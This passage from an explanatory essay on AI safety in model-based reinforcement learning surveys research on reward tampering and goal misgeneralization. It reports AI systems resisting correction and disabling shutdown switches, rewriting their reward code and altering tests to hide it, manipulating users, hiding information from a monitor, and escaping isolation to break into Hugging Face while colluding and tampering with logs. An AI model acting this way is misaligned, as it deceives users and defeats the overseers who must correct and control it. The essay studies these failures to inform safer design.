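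Scoring with the present function raises another problem when people want to correct that function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. By mistake, the initial reward function rewards rocks. A user corrects it if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. The best policy depends on the design:

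- An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds.
- An agent that scores plans with its present function, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions, avoids both the user and the tiles. It goes on collecting rocks.
- An agent that scores plans with its present function, but plans as though that function will stay in force, has no reason to avoid the user. It gets corrected and collects diamonds.

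Agents with the third design are the easiest to correct, but they also have no reason to protect their reward function from accidental damage. Their indifference to corrections depends on two assumptions: the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and it scores states of the world, not future versions of itself. The first assumption fails if, for example, other people or agents can read the function, because the agent might then change it to win their cooperation. These results describe ideal agents that find the best plan, and Everitt and colleagues leave practical algorithms based on the designs to later work.

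They also analyse a design in which the agent maximises the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Nothing the agent does to the user can change that reward function, but the agent still has a reason to learn more about it. This is usually welcome, but it could include interrogating the user by force.

### Rewarding what the model believes

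The lamp works because the reward depends on the sensor reading. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed making it depend on the world that the agent infers from its readings. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions. It then calculates

utility = sum over possible states of (probability of the state × value of the state)

In the workshop, the value of a state would be the number of good parts in the tray. If the agent has set up the lamp itself, its model might assign 99 per cent probability to "flashes and no parts" and 1 per cent to "real parts". The lamp plan is then worth 0.01 × 171, or about 1.7, less than the 12.2 for honest work.

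Hibbard proved a result of this kind for a small environment with three true-or-false variables. The agent earns 1 whenever its action matches a variable it cannot see directly, and it can replace its own observations with anything it likes. The variables follow a fixed pattern, but each step has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it at random. An agent that replaces its observations loses track of the pattern and ends up guessing, which earns 0.5 a step on average, so the best policy is to keep observing accurately. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears if the environment is fully predictable, because the agent no longer needs to observe once it has learned the pattern. His case also rests on two examples, not a general proof.

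A bigger difficulty is finding "good parts" in a learned model. The designer has to describe them before the model exists and hope that something in it fits the description. MuZero's hidden state would be a poor place to look, because it may not distinguish ten parts from ten flashes if the counter reads the same for both. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations favors representing progress on a task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. In the workshop, weighing the tray every evening would provide such an observation, as long as the agent could not interfere with the scales.

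Further training can also change how the model represents its beliefs. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a counterexample in which the utility function values a state because the agent receives a reward of 1 in it. If that state includes the agent's deception of its own sensor, the agent gets the highest utility by deceiving itself. Hibbard replied that his functions were different in spirit. The counterexample and the reply can both be right, because his proposal works only if the utility refers to the parts themselves and not to any record of them.

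### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

Hibbard leaves the designer to specify what the agent should value. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that must infer this from its rewards. In their main illustration, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. Two hypotheses fit all the agent's past data: its reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera reads. The agent can tell them apart by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera.

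The argument has six premises:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it experiments when the information is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. The experiment costs little, whichever hypothesis is true.
5. With enough possible actions, the agent can probably find some way to take control of its reward.
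6. An advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents, such as people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

Suppose the box normally shows 0.6. If the camera hypothesis is true, the paper would raise the reward by 0.4 a step, or 400 over the next 1,000 steps. If it is false, the agent loses at most the 0.6 it could have earned during the test. The test is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 0.15 per cent, so a mild bias towards the intended hypothesis would not prevent the test.

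Holding a sheet of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera produces a reward of 1, because the camera supplies the reward. The agent's best plan is then to keep a "1" there and make sure that nobody removes it. More energy and equipment could always make this slightly more certain. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the conclusion, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

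The third premise is the easiest to attack, because designers choose how an agent interprets its reward. An agent that scores plans with its present reward function, or one built on Hibbard's principle, would treat the two hypotheses differently, but such designs work only if their own assumptions hold. The fifth premise fails for agents with a narrow range of actions. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* concedes this in a summary that otherwise accepts the argument. For example, a program that only sets the compression of video frames cannot hold up a piece of paper. The second premise does not fit a very pessimistic agent, which might refuse the experiment because it could go badly. Cohen and Hutter designed such an agent themselves. The 2022 paper discusses risk aversion, short planning horizons and imitation of people as remedies, but raises concerns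 about each.

A more basic objection is that training with rewards may not necessarily produce an agent that pursues reward. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* includes this objection among its questions for Cohen. Whether the objection holds depends on what the agent's learned policy and value function come to favour. It is weaker against a planner that explicitly searches for the highest predicted reward each time it acts. The argument it challenges is therefore most relevant to model-based agents, although no experiment has tested that argument as a whole.

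### Language models that went after the score

Experiments show that agents can interfere with their scoring when given the chance. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly sophisticated ways, starting with flattering the user. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It rewrote its reward in only 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also altered tests in a way that hid the change. A model without the earlier training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out this behaviour, but they never trained the model to edit its reward.

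A larger case occurred outside such experiments in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models were involved, all running with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

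OpenAI let three outside researchers spend a total of six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, summarised the main findings under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept such cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

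*The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, and that METR concluded their motive was to understand how the scorer worked. It also reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. This makes the case harder to investigate, because investigators rely on transcripts to find out what the agents did.

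These agents were language models without a separate world model, and OpenAI was evaluating them, not training them. The incident is therefore good evidence that capable agents may investigate the scorer and try to influence it, but little evidence about agents that search a learned model for the highest reward. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the guardrails it uses for released products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

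### Changing the user instead of serving the user

When the reward comes from a person, an agent can also raise it by influencing that person. For example, an agent might recommend video clips and get each viewer's rating as its reward. A viewer gives documentaries 7 points and sensational clips 5, but after 20 sensational clips the viewer's taste changes, and each further one gets 9.

Suppose an agent recommends 100 clips to a viewer and earns 7 points for each documentary. Sensational clips earn 5 points each for the first 20, then 9 each once they have changed the viewer's taste. Documentaries earn 700 points in total, and sensational clips earn 820. An agent that plans fewer than 40 clips ahead recommends documentaries, and one that plans more than 40 ahead recommends sensational clips and changes the viewer's taste. If the agent scores both plans by the viewer's present taste, the sensational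 clips earn only 500, so the incentive to change that taste disappears. But the same rule would keep the agent from introducing someone to music they would come to love, so somebody has to decide which changes in taste are acceptable.

Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more "likes". Micah Carroll and colleagues studied the incentive to influence users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated users. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender, which amounts to a world model of the users. They then trained recommenders to avoid causing preference shifts very different from those expected under recommenders considered safe. In the simulations, these recommenders avoided manipulation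 and still kept users engaged. A world model that could help an agent influence people can thus also help designers detect that influence.

Language models can learn to influence users without a separate world model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users in tasks that included giving advice and making bookings. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the problem. The simulated users were also language models, so the experiment shows which behaviour the training rewards but not how often real people would be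 manipulated or deceived.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human judgements of its answers. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After the training, they approved more answers, but the answers were correct no more often. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on questions about long texts and by 18.3 per cent on programming tasks. The researchers had not asked the model to mislead anyone. With more time the evaluators might have caught more errors, but companies that collect thousands of judgements also have to limit the time for each one.

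### MONA: one step at a time, with approval

The recommender in the example changes a viewer's taste only if it plans at least 40 clips ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use this dependence on the horizon as a safeguard. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary training, an action gets credit for all the reward that follows it. In MONA it gets credit only for

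immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. In the planner's score described earlier, MONA cuts the horizon to one step and replaces the value function with the overseer's judgement. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

In one of the tests, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and get the 1-point reward twice.

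If the intended plan takes five steps and the plan that blocks the camera takes twelve, their total rewards are 0.95 and 1.88, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. MONA instead scores each step by its immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast of the reward the agent could still get by doing the task as intended. The first step of the intended plan leaves four more, so it scores −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95. If the first step towards the camera leaves six steps to complete the task as intended, it scores −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93. Neither score includes the second reward, so the agent takes the intended step, even if the overseer doesn't know that the camera can be blocked.

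Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, takes the final rates from the original researchers' released data. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of cases, and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues also started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so.

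The MONA experiments also tested language models on two-step tasks. In the first task, a model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for passing them, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on tests it had not written.

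In the second task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model exceeded 0.4 by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries, and a monitor did not detect this. The MONA model stayed at about 0.4, and changing the nationality in an application had little effect on its decisions.

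The researchers built all three tasks to bring out this kind of cheating, and they told the programming model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The monitor's role in the loan task is also less clear than it seems, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality and it still hid the information. The experiments show that MONA can remove an incentive to cheat over several steps, but they are too simple to show how well it would work in a factory or an office.

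The source of the approval matters a great deal. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model instead of a forecast, the agent cheated again by learning to write summaries that influenced the copy. This is a problem for model-based agents, because a natural way to give approval is to run each plan through the world model and approve those that end well. Farquhar and colleagues warn that approval based on how the agent's own plan turns out in a perfect simulator creates about the same incentives as ordinary training. An imperfect simulator would rule out only the tricks it cannot represent.

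MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. Although the agent has no incentive to spend weeks winning over an evaluator to get easier approval later, it still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by telling the evaluator what they want to hear. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for a person to judge and too small to do serious harm.

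MONA's main drawback is that it can perform worse, because it cannot easily learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol first looked like a mistake to top players, and Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would probably not have found it. MONA does find the best possible policy when the overseer's forecasts are perfect, and with an expert's forecasts it does at least as well as the expert.

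Replacing perfect approval with a learned approximation may reduce performance even more. Heath's best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes this to very short training, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original experiments. Longer training might improve the result or bring the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems and would improve monitoring first. They developed it for agents whose plans people can no longer understand well enough to check.

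## What the agent comes to prefer: the learned value function outside its training

MONA replaces the value function in the agent's score with an overseer's forecast. Most model-based agents keep the value function because their rollouts are too short to show how a plan ends. DayDreamer's robots predicted less than a second ahead and relied on the value function to estimate the reward after that. The true reward arrives only once the agent has acted, so it has to compare plans using a learned estimate. Even with an accurate world model and a well-designed reward, an agent will choose badly if that estimate is wrong for the situations its plans lead to.

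### How the value function learns

The usual training method is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate by comparing it with a slightly later one:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

Here, s is the situation the agent was in, r the reward that followed, s′ the next situation and γ the discount factor. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is positive when the outcome is better than the agent expected and negative when it is worse.

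Suppose the workshop agent always cuts with a worn tool, which earns 4 points a minute, and its value function starts at 0. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the first update raises the estimate to 0.4 and the second to about 0.8. Each update closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap to the true value of 40, so the estimate reaches about 25 after 100 updates and 39.7 after 500.

A situation that produces no reward can still gain value if it usually comes before one that does. This is how an agent learns to sharpen a tool. For the same reason, anything that reliably precedes a reward can become valuable to the agent, even if it doesn't contribute to the reward.

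An agent with two possible states can store the value of each in a table. A robot with a camera rarely receives the same image twice, so its value function is a neural network that calculates a value from features of the situation. Updating the value of one situation therefore also changes the values of other situations that share those features.

### When two features separate

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for putting a part in a tray, and throughout training the tray stands under a green lamp. Its value function is a weighted sum of two features:

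V = w(lamp) × lamp + w(tray) × tray

The lamp is large and bright, so its feature equals 3 when it is in view, while the tray's feature equals 1. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its feature, so the lamp's weight grows three times as fast. Starting from zero, the weights settle at 3 for the lamp and 1 for the tray, where the prediction is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. This prediction is exact, so further training with the lamp and tray together doesn't change the weights.

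Then someone moves the tray to another bench. The value function gives the bench with only the lamp 9 points and the bench with the tray 1 point. A planner with a perfect world model predicts where each plan leads and still takes the part to the lamp. Longer rollouts may not help, because the network that predicts rewards was trained on the same scenes and can make the same mistake.

When the robot puts the part under the lamp, it gets no reward, so the error is −9. With α = 0.1, this one update lowers the value of the lamp alone from 9 to 0.9. The robot recovers quickly, but only after a mistake, which in this case misplaces at most one part.

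Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In new situations, the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the reward only during training. Unlike in specification gaming, the reward is correct and the agent earns little of it. Goal misgeneralization also differs from incompetence, since the robot delivers the part without dropping it.

A better world model makes the agent more competent, but it does not correct the value function. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when a planner's learned reward model is systematically biased, better predictions of what will happen could increase goal misgeneralization, because the planner would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

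### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents on simple video games with randomly generated levels, then changed one pattern that had held during training.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
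| CoinRun: reach a coin past obstacles | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Usually ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Target is a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

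In the last game, only chests earned a reward, and opening each one required a key. Keys were scarce and all useful during training. In the test, half of them were useless, but the agent collected them anyway. Sometimes it also tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many it had collected. The maze with a line differs because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and the agent went by colour.

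Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic, using 950 images with and without a visible coin. The critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to other places, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic and the policy had learned different goals, both of them wrong. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the critic gave its highest value to standing just in front of the wall, but the policy ran through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it.

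These agents learned with PPO, a model-free method, so they had no world model, and their policy networks chose actions without search. The finding about the critic is the most relevant to planning, because a model-based agent would use a critic like this to estimate the value of the states where its plans end. Such an agent might run to the wall and stop there. The experiments did not test this directly by training Dreamer or MuZero with the coin in a fixed place and then moving it.

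More varied training helped. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the CoinRun agent missed the coin much less often. In the cheese maze, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear during training was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes choosing training levels so that training minimises the agent's largest loss of reward in any single level. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most a thousandth of the average reward, so training that only has to come within 1 per cent of the best average can end with this agent. But the agent may lose all the reward in that one level, and minimax-regret training would have to reduce that loss however rare the level is.

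The paper proves that this objective rules out goal misgeneralization in its formal setting, even when training achieves the objective only approximately. In grid worlds, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary random variation, though they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. The method also needs levels in which the two features appear apart. If the robot's simulator always puts the tray under the lamp, no choice among its levels will reveal the problem.

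### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

The best evidence about value errors in a planner comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers first attacked it, trains by self-play and uses tree search, much like AlphaZero. Its value network learns to predict who will win. The search uses the true rules, so KataGo always computes the board after a move correctly, but its value network can still be wrong about who will win from that position.

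Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not inspect its weights. The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

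The ring attack won every game when KataGo played without search. It won 97 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions, which takes more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, the attack won 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help.

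In games that KataGo lost, its value network typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Searching further ahead helps because the search can reach the capture, but until it does, it relies on the network's false estimate.

KataGo's search was still aimed at winning, and the program just played badly around the rings, so this is not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. The attack also took about 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo, and apparently nobody had exploited the weakness in ordinary play since the program's release in 2019. But a planner can find errors in its value function without an opponent. It searches for plans with high values, so it tends to choose plans whose values are overestimated, just as it tends to choose plans that look good because of errors in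 predicted events.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of practice games from positions that arise in the ring attack. The second was to alternate, for nine rounds, between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. Both largely worked against the attacks used in training, so the researchers trained new attacks.

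| Repair | New attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from known positions, late 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from known positions, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |

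According to the project's web page *Iterated adversarial training*, increasing KataGo's search to 4,096 positions reduced the win rate of the last of these attacks to 4 per cent. The third repair replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, but ring attacks beat that version too.

Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play itself is a cause. An agent whose only opponent shares its blind spots may never lose because of them. To a person, the new rings look like small variations on the old one, and the defense is easy to explain to a beginner, but the network learned each variation without learning the general rule. For a robot or an industrial plant, this suggests that adding an accident to the training data may not prevent similar ones.

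### Plans inside a network without a planner

The CoinRun agents had no separate planner, but other model-free agents seem to have developed one in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network with an internal memory that learned the game without a world model. They found a representation of a plan that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps in advance and influences what it does. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps. The agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute, and they found that training rewards this.

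*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decoded such plans as arrows on the board. The arrows tend to connect particular boxes to particular targets, and often form a complete solution very early in the game. The plans contain fewer mistakes about the boxes than about the agent's own route. The agent seems to decide where the boxes should go and then work out how to get behind them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later described the mechanism in the network's weights and activations.

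*General agents contain world models* (2025) adds theoretical support. It proves that if a policy can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals, an algorithm can recover an approximate world model from the policy alone. The theorem implies almost nothing about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. For more general agents, it suggests that building an agent without a world model does not guarantee that it cannot plan.

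These methods might one day let engineers see that the robot's plan ends at the lamp before it moves. However, the Sokoban studies decode what the agent is about to do, not why it values the result. They also use small boards on which researchers know what to look for. Researchers have not yet tested whether the same methods would work on Dreamer's internal states, or on a robot whose plans involve people.

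### New plans, and corrections that come too late

The experiments so far use games in which a wrong goal does no damage. Steven Byrnes argues that the same weakness could become catastrophic in much more capable model-based agents. He describes the mechanism in *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AI, revised in January 2026. He applies it to Silver and Sutton's proposal in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

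Many different value functions fit the same history of rewards. They assign similar values to familiar plans but may assign different values to new ones. An agent is useful partly because it can think of new plans, such as an invention, but the same ability might lead it to think of copying itself to another computer. The value function wasn't trained on either plan, so it has to estimate their value from their resemblance to old plans. These estimates become less reliable as the agent's plans become more inventive.

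The value function can attach value only to things the world model represents. Byrnes compares this to someone who gets punched by one twin, mistakes her for the other, and becomes nervous around the wrong person. Later changes to the world model can also cause problems. An agent might learn to do "what the user wants" while its model treats the user as having one consistent set of wishes. Once it learns that people want contradictory things, it is unclear what its old goal refers to.

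Byrnes acknowledges that an agent usually corrects errors of this kind if it keeps learning. It carries out the bad plan, gets a poor reward and lowers its estimate, as the robot did with the lamp. He is concerned about two exceptions. The agent may take an irreversible action, such as editing the reward function or sending a copy of itself elsewhere. Or it may wrongly give a situation a low value, avoid it, and so never discover the mistake.

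His example of avoidance is a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values. The drug would trigger the brain's innate reward, but the person never takes it, so they never have the experience that would change those values. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the drug's effect. Most of us approve of this, but a programmer who relied on reward to shape an agent's goals would have a problem if the agent avoided or disabled that reward.

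A world model could correct some of the critic's errors in advance, because Dreamer's critic learns from imagined rollouts as well as real ones. If the reward predictor correctly predicted zero reward for a part placed under the lamp, the critic could learn this before any real part was wasted. But the reward predictor is also learned, so its prediction for an event unlike any in its data may be no better than the critic's.

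### Why an agent might resist repair

Byrnes expects the usual cycle of switching off, changing and retraining an agent to fail once the agent can foresee it, because the agent would then treat it like any other obstacle to its plans. The argument does not require the agent to value its own survival.

Suppose the workshop agent only cuts with a worn tool, earning 4 points a minute, and its world model predicts that an engineer will switch it off after five minutes. It could spend the first minute disabling the switch.

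| Discount factor | Work until the engineer switches it off | Disable the switch, then work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16.4 | 36.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.75 | 4.0 |

The more far-sighted agent disables the switch, although its reward counts only parts. It would make the same choice if each part earned twice as many points, or if the reward were for something else it could keep producing. The less far-sighted agent leaves the switch alone because, after discounting, it would lose more reward from the delay than it would gain from the later parts. The result also depends on a world model that represents the switch and an action that can disable it.

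Researchers call such intermediate aims instrumental goals. In Byrnes's example, an agent that wants to cure cancer would have reasons to avoid being shut down or reprogrammed, to gain money and influence, and to make more agents with the same aim. Almost any long-term goal gives an agent similar reasons, so developers could install a dangerous motive by accident. Everitt and colleagues found a small example in their grid, where an agent of one design avoided the user who would have corrected its reward.

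Byrnes thinks the danger comes mainly from preferences about the state of the world weeks or months ahead, because power or security gained now can help satisfy them later. An agent that also cared about how it acts, for example about leaving people in control, might not resist. He thinks an agent with no long-term preferences would be safer but would lose out commercially to agents that have them. People have both kinds of preference, and he expects that a capable AI could too, but nobody knows how to give an AI the right mixture.

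An agent that expects developers to correct its aims also has a reason to hide them. Early agents might try to hide their aims and fail, which would be a warning. Byrnes expects developers to train away the visible behaviour, conclude that they have solved the problem, and carry on. This is a prediction about future agents, which the coin, Go and Sokoban experiments don't test.

### Indifference as the starting point

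An agent might still leave people unharmed if it cared about them, but Byrnes argues that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will not care unless something in its reward makes it. A person without social feelings who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream. This is useful if the person already wants ice cream, but it gives them no reason to care whether Ahmed gets any. Similarly, an agent can have a world model that predicts people's wishes very accurately and still be indifferent to those wishes.

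In Byrnes's view, most people respond to others differently because the human brain has innate rewards for company, approval and following norms. Silver and Sutton's measurements of profit, health or exam results include nothing similar. An agent trained on them would cooperate when doing so increased its reward. Byrnes expects it to stop when cooperation no longer did, because good behaviour in the 95 per cent of cases where it increases reward does not create a motive to behave well in the other 5 per cent.

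Byrnes thinks a better reward function probably exists, because some intelligent and ambitious people have good values. He has not found one, and says nobody else has either. He favours rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking, not only on what it does. Methods for reading plans inside networks could contribute to such a reward, but he expects many versions of the idea to fail.

### Does the agent want the reward itself?

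The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's habits without becoming its goal. During training, a reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. A robot rewarded for filling trays might therefore come to favour full trays, or green lamps, without representing the reward signal at all. If so, even a very capable agent would not necessarily try to seize control of its reward.

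Byrnes partly agrees. In the comments on his essay, he says such agents tend to want noticeable things in the world that came just before the reward. If pressing a red button gives the reward, an agent may want the button pressed but have no interest in short-circuiting the wire behind it, even if it understands how the wire works. He does not find this reassuring, because the agent might still take the button by force.

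Whether Turner's claim holds for an explicit planner depends on what the planner maximises and how far ahead it predicts. Take the earlier plan in which the workshop agent spends a minute rewriting its counter to report 100 parts a minute. Its value function, learned from honest cutting, gives 40 to any situation with a worn tool and 46 to a sharp one, whatever the counter reports. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two plans score as follows:

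| Steps predicted before using the value function | Sharpen, then cut | Rewrite the counter, then idle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.4 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 41.4 | 200.2 |

If the agent predicts only one step ahead, it judges the rewritten counter by its old values and keeps working, as Turner's argument would suggest. If it looks three steps ahead and its model predicts the false rewards, it includes them in its plan and rewrites the counter. Training in imagination can remove this difference, because the critic can learn from the imagined rewards and pass their value back to the first step. Turner's claim is therefore weakest for agents that predict their own reward well and search many steps ahead.

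Byrnes describes the dilemma this creates. If the value function learns to predict reward perfectly, it will also give a high value to seizing control of the reward. If it doesn't, the agent's values differ from its reward, which is goal misgeneralization. He concludes that developers should judge each change in the value function by whether it brings the agent closer to what they want, rather than aim for perfect prediction.

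### Gradual correction, human brains and human data

Silver is cautious about the gradual correction that he and Sutton propose. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he says he does not claim to have the answers and that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes accepts that most errors correct themselves, so the two sides mainly disagree about errors that are irreversible the first time they happen, and about whether an agent will hide its errors. The Go repairs offer some support for each side, because extra training largely protected KataGo against the attacks it had practised against, but not against new ones.

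Sutton has also questioned why people assume the worst about AIs that do not exist yet. Byrnes replies that Sutton himself predicts the abilities of such AIs by reasoning about their algorithms, and that people can reason about their motives in the same way.

Byrnes regards the brain as a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software, but others doubt the comparison. One commenter on his essay argues that evolution and culture did most of the learning, and that people refuse drugs and care about real events because of this inheritance rather than what they learn in one lifetime. Another suggests that evolution may have built special protections into the brain's learning system. If they are right, an artificial agent with a simple reward might be more inclined than a person to seize control of it. These objections therefore weaken Byrnes's evidence, but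 they don't suggest that the agents he describes are safer.

Byrnes treats language models as a different and more hopeful case. In their first stage of training they learn to continue human text, so they come to write what they see people write. A model can acquire ordinary human kindness this way without being rewarded for it. Byrnes thinks this counts in favour of today's language models, but he expects the benefit to shrink as reinforcement learning accounts for more of their behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is consistent with this expectation, although it does not show which part of the training was responsible.

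Some model-based agents also start from human behaviour. MoDem-V2 began by imitating demonstrations, and Dreamer 4 was penalised in training for acting very differently from human players. Imitation may give such agents some human habits, but they learn little about how to treat others from copying how people stack boxes or dig for diamonds. Ineffable Intelligence, Silver's company, plans to use no pre-training, so its agents would have to get any concern for people from their rewards.

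## Limits and checks on what the agent may do

A badly chosen reward or a misleading value function causes harm only when the agent carries out a harmful plan. A world model predicts where a plan leads before the agent acts on it, so engineers can use the model to reject plans as well as to find them. The planner, a separate program, or a person can check the plans. Each check needs a definition of harm, predictions accurate enough to reveal it, and something safer for the agent to do instead.

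### A price on harm

The standard way to build a limit into the task is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step produces a cost c as well as a reward r, and the agent looks for the policy that will

maximise E[r(0) + γ × r(1) + γ² × r(2) + …]

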